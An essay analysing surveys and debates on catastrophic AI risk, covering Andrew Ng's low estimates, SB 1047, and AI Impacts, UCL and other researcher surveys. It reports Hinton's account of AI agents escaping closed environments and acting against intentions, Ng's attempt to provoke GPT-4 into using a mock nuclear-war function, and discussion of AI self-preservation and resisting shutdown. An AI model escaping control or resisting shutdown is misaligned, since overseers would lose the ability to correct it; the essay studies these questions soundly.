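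Ng's estimate could also be wrong. If you are 90% sure that one in ten million is right, but think there is a 10% chance that the true figure is one in a hundred, your overall estimate should be about one in 1,000. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that Ng is mistaken. He told the senators that people tend to overestimate very unlikely disasters, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. That tendency is a good reason to distrust alarming guesses, but it doesn't show that a very small guess is reliable.

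Ng gave a low figure for the first step because he thought advanced systems already knew that people wanted them to obey the law and avoid harm. According to TechSpot's *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat*, he had tried to get GPT-4 to "kill us all" by giving it a pretend function for starting a nuclear war and telling it to reduce carbon emissions, but he couldn't get it to use the function. This was reassuring about GPT-4, though nuclear war is about the easiest harm for a model to recognise.

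The incidents of 2026 are harder to reconcile with Ng's view. At a conference that August, Hinton pointed to AI agents that had escaped from closed environments at leading companies and done "things people did not intend them to do" (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*). These incidents show that a system can be clever enough to identify what people want and still do something else, although none of the agents adopted a goal of killing anyone. Ng, who was on the same stage, acknowledged the security risks and said he objected to the story of AI as a separate species that could take over the world.

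### Motors, blenders and AI models

Ng wants governments to regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. He told the senators that an electric motor is a technology, while a blender or an electric car is an application. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could drive equipment in a bioweapons laboratory, so he thinks it makes sense to regulate medical devices and weapons, not motors. He objected for the same reason to a recent White House executive order that measured a model's risk by the computing power used to train it.

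Ng did support some regulation. He wanted stricter requirements for applications that reach more people, mandatory transparency for large platforms, and more money for government agencies to estimate the risks of AI, including catastrophic ones.

Regulating only applications works well for a medical chatbot, because its maker can say what it is for and test whether it does that. It works less well for an AI agent that can do almost anything on a computer. A motor does nothing until someone puts it into a machine, but an agent can cause trouble before it becomes a product. Ng's definition of AI technology includes systems still being tested in a company's data centre, with no outside users. Some of the agents that worried Hinton were in closed environments like this, so rules that covered only applications could have missed them.

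Ng is right that size is a crude measure of danger, but so is the number of users, which he wanted to use himself. Regulators often need a crude measure to decide which companies to look at more closely.

The European Union's AI Act does not divide the risks as Ng does. Constantin points out that one passage lists both the risks Ng wants to prioritise, such as cyberattacks, and the loss of control he calls fiction.

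### Openness and the fight over SB 1047

Ng's main fear about regulation is that it will stop companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify. In October 2023, he and LeCun signed a joint statement on AI safety and openness, which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published just before an international AI safety summit in Britain. The signers accepted that people could misuse open models, but argued that the same was true of closed ones, that public scrutiny makes technology safer, and that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

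Ng made a similar case to the Senate, where he said that open-source software is often very secure because people find its flaws and fix them quickly. But a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove the safety training from their own copies. Benzinga reported that Hinton mocked the argument for openness by suggesting that people should open-source nuclear weapons too. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford researcher who built an image collection central to progress in computer vision, told the August 2026 conference that the choice is not simply between open and closed. She gave the example of nuclear physics, where scientists publish most of their work openly while governments tightly control uranium.

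These arguments became a political fight in 2024 over a California bill, SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have faced liability if it caused a catastrophe such as a mass-casualty attack. Small start-ups could not have afforded to train a model that large, but Ng worried about start-ups that build on large models released by others, because a company might stop releasing a model if it could be liable for what strangers did with it.

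Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while Ng, LeCun and Li opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic criticised an early version, then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest models without considering whether anyone was using them in risky settings. This objection was close to Ng's complaint about horsepower.

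OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if large companies simply wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Their opposition doesn't refute Ng's claim about motives, because they may have preferred other rules, such as federal ones. But more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported the bill, including people from companies that were fighting it, and Ng's account of corporate self-interest does little to explain their support.

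## Surveys that ask for the probability of catastrophe

People who took a side on SB 1047, signed a letter or gave an interview are a poor guide to what AI builders in general believe, because researchers with no strong opinion have little reason to publish one. A better method is to survey thousands of researchers, as AI Impacts, a research project based in Berkeley, California, did in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its surveys are the source of the often repeated claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction. The median answer was about 5%, but that figure is a poor summary of the full set of answers.

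### Who took part and what they answered

The organisers invited everyone they could reach who had recently published at certain leading AI venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. Most of these venues were conferences, where most machine learning research appears. In 2016 and 2022 they used two, NeurIPS and ICML. For 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, which brought the number of invitations to about 20,000. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, explains in *FAQ* (2025), her defence of them, that the invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The organisers also paid people to take part, typically $50, and sent several reminders.

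| Survey | When researchers answered | Respondents | Response rate | Median probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | mid-2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% on two questions, 10% on a third |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% on three questions, 10% on a fourth |
| 2024 | 2024 | 1,580 | probably under 10% | at least 10% on at least one question |

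The estimated response rate for 2024 is well under 10%, based on 1,580 replies and Grace's mention of tens of thousands of people who did not reply.

In the oldest question about catastrophe, researchers assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 AI Impacts added a more direct question about how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents got a version that named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. A third version, added in 2023, covered only the next 100 years.

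In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Of the respondents, 48% gave at least 10%, and 25% gave zero.

In 2023, the survey software randomly sent each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, and about 95% of respondents answered the version they received. The general version had 1,321 answers, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

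AI Impacts published the 2024 results, titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, only in September 2026, when the answers were at least 20 months old. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander (2026) reports that over half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He says most respondents were academics without ties to a company.

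Alexander's "over half" could mean a rise in concern or almost no change, because he quotes only words that all versions of the question share. In 2023, 51% of respondents had already given at least 10% on the version about losing control. On the general version, the median was 5%, so no more than half gave 10% or more. Alexander adds that the numbers would probably be higher today, which is plausible after two years of rapid progress, but the survey doesn't measure that.

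### What the median leaves out

The mean in 2023 was more than three times the median, and both were correct. To see how this happens, suppose ten researchers gave these invented estimates, in percent:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

The median is the middle value when the answers are put in order. With ten answers, it is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, which here is 5%. The mean is the total divided by the number of people, or 163 ÷ 10 = 16.3%. Almost half of that total comes from the one person who said 80%. If that person had said 20% instead, the mean would fall to 10.3% but the median would still be 5%.

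Neither number measures the spread, which is how far apart the estimates lie. Ten people who all said 5% would agree completely, but their median would be the same as this invented group's. In the invented group, the answers still run from 1% to 20% after you remove the two lowest and the two highest. The spread also doesn't measure how unsure each person is, because someone who says 5% after years of study gives the same answer as someone who says 5% because they have no idea.

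The real answers look a lot like the invented ones. In 2022, 25% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome zero probability, 48% gave it at least 10%, and only 27% gave an answer in between. The median of 5% falls in that middle range, so the view that headlines present as typical, that the risk is small but real, is a minority view.

The mean is the right way to combine the ten invented estimates into one probability if you think each person is equally likely to be right. The median is safer if you suspect that a few people answered carelessly. The share of researchers who answered zero and the share who answered 10% or more give a better description of what researchers believe. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same question and found that their answers varied less than the researchers' did, which is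 unsurprising if the models largely repeat published material such as these surveys.

### One survey, several headlines

News outlets reported the 2023 results quite differently. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* began with AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. But the version of the question that mentioned losing control had a median of 10%, and every version counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) opened with "Phew", said that experts had "only" given an average of 5%, and then asked whether 5% was good or bad. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5% a mean, but the mean was about three times as high.

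The Decoder's headline, *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*, fits the data best. The article also reports that about 35% of respondents wanted AI development to go slower, a similar share wanted it to go faster, and 27% were content with the current speed.

Accurate survey figures can support either an alarming or a reassuring headline. "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe" is true for the version of the question about losing control. "Two-thirds of AI researchers expect more good than harm" is also true, since Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The two headlines partly describe the same people, because 48% of those optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to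 an extremely good one.

### Wording and round numbers

Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the way AI Impacts frames its questions promotes the idea of an existential threat. A researcher who has never thought about extinction may assume that a serious survey would ask about it only if the probability was above zero.

Grace replies that four differently worded questions all produced medians of 5% or 10%. Half of the respondents had answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw extinction mentioned. This is good evidence that small changes of wording don't matter much. For example, the 100-year limit didn't change the median. That fits the view of a commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, who found it far-fetched that much of the risk lay more than 100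 years away. But all four questions mention extinction and require a percentage, so we can't tell from their similar medians what a very different question would produce.

The median answer to the version about losing control was twice as high as the median for catastrophe from AI in general, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. People often find a specific story more believable than a general possibility that includes it, which may be what happened here. Round numbers also make the gap look bigger than it is. Only 51% of those asked about losing control gave 10% or more, so the median would have dropped below 10% if two people in a hundred had chosen a lower number.

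The survey's questions about dates show how much wording can matter. In 2023 the combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that all occupations would be fully automated only by 2116, 69 years later, though the two events are nearly the same. Researchers who named a year for a given probability also expected human-level machines in 17 years, while those who gave a probability for a given year expected them in 34.

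The most worrying result comes from a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses. The researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction as "1 in X". The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than answers to an ordinary question. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

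A related suspicion is that people who write 5% mean "very unlikely" and would accept a far smaller number. Grace points out that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%. That seems right, and 25% of respondents in 2022 were willing to answer zero. She also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. If 5% were a careless answer, you would expect theirs to be lower. This second reply is weaker, because worry is one reason people think a lot about the subject.

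Grace has good reason to be cautious about a single, extreme result. The lightning example also pushes people towards tiny numbers, so the experiment doesn't show that those numbers are their sincere estimates. It does suggest that many people have no settled probability in mind. Randomly assigning AI researchers to one of the two formats would be an easy way to learn whether this is true of them.

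### The people who did not reply

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not answer its survey. If they all thought the risk was zero, the median for the whole group would also be zero, so the survey results alone can't rule out a large bias.

Grace gives several reasons to doubt that worry about extinction affected who responded. A 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey with such a long mailing list, and a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers got 4%. Recipients couldn't easily tell that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the last page, so few people quit when they saw those questions. In 2022 she tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, some of them linked to AI safety, and saw no systematic effect on who replied.

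Her most convincing evidence comes from respondents with little interest in the topic. The survey asked how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and only 10.3% of all respondents chose "a great deal". Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey because it frightened them.

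*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives an example of a self-selected group, the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%. The question differed slightly and was asked more than two years after the AI Impacts survey, but the AI Impacts respondents don't look much like that audience.

The critics' argument depends on the size of the bias. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others. They made up 38% of those who answered the least alarming question, so they would be about 23% of everyone contacted. For that share to be only 6%, they would have to be ten times as likely to reply, which is hard to believe when the invitation didn't mention risk.

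Some known biases also have the opposite effect. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than average and gave higher probabilities of extinction. Women also replied less often, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, though someone can be optimistic about AI's abilities and still fear them.

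The objection is stronger against the 2024 survey because a smaller share of researchers seems to have answered it. That year Grace invited non-respondents to explain themselves. Twelve did, and two of them said they stayed away because they expected such research to have bad consequences, including drawing attention away from present problems and toward long-term risks. Twelve people are far too few to measure how common this motive is, but some sceptics clearly do stay away on purpose.

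### The organisers and their funders

Scientific American discussed the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and increasingly treats AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. Someone could suspect AI Impacts of producing results that funders with such views would like.

Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. Much of it goes to respondents, and she says it would be weird to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to feel obliged to put the bias back. This is a reasonable defence against a charge of corruption, but it doesn't address the more likely problem that organisers who sincerely worry about extinction will tend to ask about it. They aren't neutral, and AI Impacts' website advertises a blog post on "why AI is a doom-risk".

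The organisers' opinions are a reason to check their work, just as Ng's investments are a reason to check his. AI Impacts has made this fairly easy by publishing its questions, anonymised data from 2022, and a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with open-source code. A critic who thinks the wording inflated the answers can write a better question and send it to similar researchers.

### How much the guesses are worth

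Grace's best defence against the charge of bias is that people who have barely thought about the subject give the same median as everyone else. But if so, their answers can't owe much to specialist study of the danger. Many of them may have picked 5% because it sounds suitably small for something they can't rule out.

Grace and colleagues write that AI researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. Individual estimates differ so much that most must be far from correct. The date forecasts give further reason for doubt, since the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In a 2025 survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one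 of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040 at 30%, while another quarter put it at 81%.

Grace still thinks the guesses are useful because they refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that claim were true, the public could relax. The surveys also refute the idea that insiders are united in alarm, since a quarter of respondents in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome no chance at all. Both conclusions depend only on how many researchers hold each view, so they stand even if every one of the probabilities is a poor forecast.

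It is less certain which outcome respondents had in mind. AI Impacts included "disempowerment" to cover anything that would end humanity's control over its future. Grace admits that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability, since some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. "A 5% chance of extinction" is therefore a misleading summary even for people who accept the rest of the survey.

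### A lower bar for catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed specialists in AI risk instead of AI researchers in general. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions, see how the group answered and can then revise their answers. Almost all of the 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, while 102 worked at universities. They gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030.

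That sounds far more frightening than the AI Impacts results and covers a much shorter period, but the study calls an outcome catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A severe hurricane can do that much financial damage. A million deaths would be an appalling disaster but would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive. An expert could, without contradiction, give a financial crash caused by AI a 20% chance by 2030 and human extinction no chance.

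The estimates are also hard to combine because the risks overlap. One cyberattack, for example, might count under several of them. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. With overlap, the probability could be lower, so the experts needn't believe it is that high.

The participants were likely to be more worried than AI researchers as a whole, because people who think AI is harmless seldom spend years studying its risks. Seeing one another's answers may also have moved the experts toward agreement, so a Delphi study is better at finding where specialists can agree than at measuring how much they disagreed at the start.

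## Surveys that ask what researchers worry about and want

The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers to estimate the chance of human extinction as a percentage. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

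A survey can meet his objection by letting researchers name their own worries, as a team at University College London (UCL) did in the summer of 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. This figure and the 5% median from AI Impacts measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

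### An open question

The UCL team collected 43,325 papers posted online since 2020 in four areas of AI, then emailed 99,516 of their authors, picked at random. This group was broader than the one AI Impacts invited, because it included scientists who apply AI to other subjects and social scientists who study it. The team received 4,260 usable responses. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government. Three-quarters said their job mostly involved AI.

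The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" drew 3,718 answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories by hand. The team then refined the categories and applied them to the remaining answers, ending with 51 categories.

Even the most common worry, malicious use of AI, made up only 10.6% of answers. It was followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Hype, at 5.1%, came up more often than existential risk. One researcher who cited hype complained that people either overhype AI or treat it as evil, as if we lived in a science fiction film. In 1.0% of answers, the worry was that AI progress would stall.

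### Why a top worry is not a probability

Suppose 100 researchers each give AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction and a 90% chance of making fraud much worse. All 100 might name fraud as their biggest worry, because it is nearly certain and has already begun. The median probability of extinction would then be 5%, though nobody named it. If each researcher instead gave extinction a 1% chance but named it because nothing else would be as bad, the median would fall to 1% while the share naming extinction would rise to 100%.

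Homeowners behave like the first group. Few would call fire their biggest worry about the house, but most insure against it.

Specialists can rank a risk low and still think it fairly likely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of specialists both ranked the risks and estimated their probabilities. The panel placed weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, the centralisation of power and false information among the most important risks. But it also gave 18 of the 24 risks, including at least 14 outside those four, more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

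The UCL result therefore doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is. It also doesn't show how many of them worry about it at all, since someone whose second-biggest worry was extinction had no reason to mention it. Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, answers the title question of the article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because the survey suggests only that the threat is seldom their main concern.

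In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%. The researchers' answers are harder to reconcile with the 5% median, because most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, however much they wanted to reach the destination.

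Perhaps many respondents were thinking of the AI they used in 2024, or weighed only the outcomes they considered likely. Or researchers who write 5% in a survey may not entirely mean it.

### What counts as a worry about extinction

The figure of 3.4% depends heavily on where the UCL team drew the boundaries between categories. Several other categories also contain fears about very capable AI:

| Category | Share of answers | An example, in paraphrase |
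|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Armies and greedy companies will use fairly stupid AI for their own benefit |
| Misuse | 9.9% | A powerful tool may fall into the wrong hands |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | People will let AI make important decisions without knowing if it serves our interests |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | A rogue AI takes over and humanity dies out |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | AGI is the most interesting worry |
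| Unspecified safety | 1.6% | AGI is coming and we aren't ready to make it safe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans eventually lose power as AI becomes more capable |

The last five rows add up to 12.0%, more than any single category in the survey. But one answer could count towards up to three categories, so a researcher who feared that an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill everyone might appear in three of those rows. The share of answers that mention at least one of the five is therefore between 4%, if they overlap as much as the rules allowed, and 12%, if they don't overlap at all.

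The true figure is probably closer to 12%. The percentages for all the published categories add up to about 137%, so the average answer fell into about 1.4 categories and most fell into just one. But answers about extinction and control may well have overlapped more than most.

Adding up all five rows would also overstate the alarm. The person who called AGI the most interesting worry may not fear extinction, and an AI that makes important decisions against our interests could just be one that judges loan applications badly. But the disempowerment row clearly belongs in any comparison with AI Impacts, whose question covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

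Some fears of extinction may also fall under the two largest categories. A researcher who worried that terrorists would use AI to design a virus that could kill billions of people would probably count under malicious use. Karanam notes that few people who mentioned misuse described a specific case, so we can't tell how much harm they had in mind.

O'Donovan and colleagues did combine categories to make a different point, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. They conclude that researchers worry mainly about what happens once AI reaches its users. That is a fair summary, but it would be just as reasonable to combine several fears about advanced AI, and the headline figure could then have been about 10% of researchers instead of 3%. Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories and that the 3%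 figure "doesn't tell the full story".

### The dispute over the response rate

O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4%. Both numbers fit the same data. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and 4,260 gave responses that were used in the final analysis (4.3%). The 4.3% figure is the fairest to compare with the 15% that AI Impacts achieved in 2023, because it is based on the people whose answers went into the results.

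The UCL team says its survey is probably the largest of AI researchers so far, but it sent about five times as many invitations as AI Impacts to get one and a half times as many respondents. A large sample reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct for differences between people who reply and people who don't, and the team assumes there were some such differences. AI Impacts paid its respondents and UCL didn't, so interest in the subject probably had more influence on who replied to UCL. An invitation from a department that studies science and society may have appealed most to researchers who already cared about social problems.

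If researchers whose main worry was existential risk were half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be 6.6% instead of 3.4%. If they were a fifth as likely to reply, it would be 15%. Even a large response bias would therefore leave them a small minority. The choice of categories matters about as much as the missing replies.

Like the organisers of the AI Impacts surveys, O'Donovan and colleagues have their own views. They write that the field of AI safety has put speculative risks ahead of more immediate ones, and they recommend that policymakers and researchers work on risks "of clear public concern" instead of speculating about the future. Their data support that advice less well than they suggest, because a count of top worries shows what occupies researchers, and a rare worry can still be about the most serious problem.

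### Belief in AGI

The survey also asked whether AGI was inevitable, without defining the term. 51% of respondents agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

This makes sense, because people who think a machine will never exist have little reason to fear it and are more likely to be annoyed by talk about it. But those who believed in AGI were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that they tended to see more benefits than risks. So belief in powerful AI seems to go with both more fear and more enthusiasm. Even among those who believed in AGI, about 95% named some other worry first.

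Working for a company made less difference. According to Karanam, about the same share of researchers in industry and in universities named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely than others to name hype (7% against 4%) and to think that the public worries too much about AI. Most of these company researchers did not work at the few leading laboratories, so the result is a poor guide to opinion inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

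### High risks and high benefits together

A question about the worst risk or the overall balance of risks and benefits can hide people who think AI is very dangerous and very useful. Luye Bao and two colleagues looked for such people in a 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, and found five groups:

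- ambivalent: 40.9% of scientists and 21.2% of the public
- ambiguous: 28.8% of scientists and 45.9% of the public
- positive: 20.6% of scientists and 4.4% of the public
- sceptical: 9.5% of scientists and 25.3% of the public
- indifferent: 0.2% of scientists and 3.1% of the public

The ambivalent scientists, the largest group, saw both high risks and high benefits. Bao and colleagues asked about AI's effects on society in general, so "high risks" doesn't mean a high chance of extinction. Still, their result fits the AI Impacts surveys, in which many respondents gave substantial probabilities to both very good and very bad outcomes. It doesn't fit a division of the field into alarmists and optimists, because an ambivalent scientist could honestly sign a warning about AI and also defend AI against its critics.

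The scientists were also much more likely than the public to be positive about AI and much less likely to be sceptical of it. This was the most striking difference between the two groups, and reporting only that scientists see high risks would leave it out.

### What researchers want

AAAI surveyed 475 members on what the field should aim for, and the results were published in 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% preferred to design AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. The wording makes the first option hard to refuse, because few people would say they wanted an unacceptable balance. Someone could also choose it because they thought AGI was a waste of money rather than a danger.

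In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is close to LeCun's view, though the answers don't show how researchers would judge today's systems.

Most respondents to the UCL survey wanted advanced AI models to be open-source, as Ng does, although the survey team left the term undefined. Most also thought that the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for those systems' effects, which can conflict with making models open-source, as the fight over SB 1047 showed. Because the survey asked about each aim separately, it doesn't show which one researchers would give up.

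According to Tech Brew, about four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Those who disagreed did not necessarily want a slowdown, since some may have been content with the current pace.

### Have researchers become more worried since 2024?

The researchers have had reasons to reconsider. Tech Brew points out that the UCL survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) also argues that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one that then does the same, was an abstract, futuristic idea until recently, but that current systems' abilities in programming, mathematics and research make it plausible.

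In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but didn't call for an immediate slowdown. Like the open letters of 2023, the petition doesn't show what the typical employee thinks.

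*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The AI Impacts surveys had already found unease about the pace of AI well beyond a small group of safety campaigners, although Sandle presents the later result as a sign that such unease is no longer confined to them.

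The new figure of "more than half" is not directly comparable with the 35% who wanted slower progress in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, so opinion may or may not have moved sharply. The 2023 question was about AI in general, while the new figure is about frontier development, the work on the most advanced systems. A university researcher could easily want a few large companies to slow down and the rest of the field to speed up. The new figure also combines people who want a slower pace with people who want a halt, which are very different policies.

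Differences between the samples could also produce a gap this large. Suppose 30% of company researchers and 60% of university researchers favoured a slowdown, and neither group changed its mind. A survey with equal numbers from both would find 45% support, while one with nine academics for every company researcher would find 57%. To show that opinion had changed, someone would have to ask researchers chosen in the same way the same question in both years. AI Impacts could do this by repeating its 2023 question about speed.

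## Why researchers disagree

The surveys by AI Impacts and University College London show how much researchers disagree, but not why. One possibility is that many sceptics have never studied the arguments for danger. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least worried. That fits this explanation, but it could equally mean that people who are already worried seek out the research.

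### A survey of 111 experts

Field emailed survey invitations to 1,090 people during a research fellowship in Cambridge, and about 10% replied. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, about 100 were doctoral students in machine learning, and about 20 were LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from the same fellowship. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

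Respondents rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated how much they agreed with nine statements, which Field based on objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. The last three columns of the table show average answers to six of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
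|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
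| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field sees two worldviews in the answers. People who regard AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that we can switch it off, and that the risks are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People who regard AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation and want researchers to take catastrophe seriously.

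These worldviews are loose groupings of beliefs. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak. Since 77% of respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The groups differed little over whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but much more over whether people could simply turn it off.

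Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, although it is one of the main arguments for expecting AI to resist shutdown. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) And 33% were unfamiliar even with the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue human values and interests.

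Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to call the risks overstated, but that correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

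### Are the sceptics uninformed?

A few safety researchers account for part of this link. There were probably only seven of them, because their published averages are all multiples of one-seventh, and an average of 1.29 means that none of the seven thought we could always turn AI off. If all seven knew scalable oversight well, leaving them out would raise the 15% to just over 20%. That is still about half of 41%, but it represents only about four people.

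People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. At least 30% of respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence" well but still expected self-preservation drives to emerge. In the machine learning part of the survey, 43% were unfamiliar with the term "empirical risk minimisation", though many of them must use the principle at work. It means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data.

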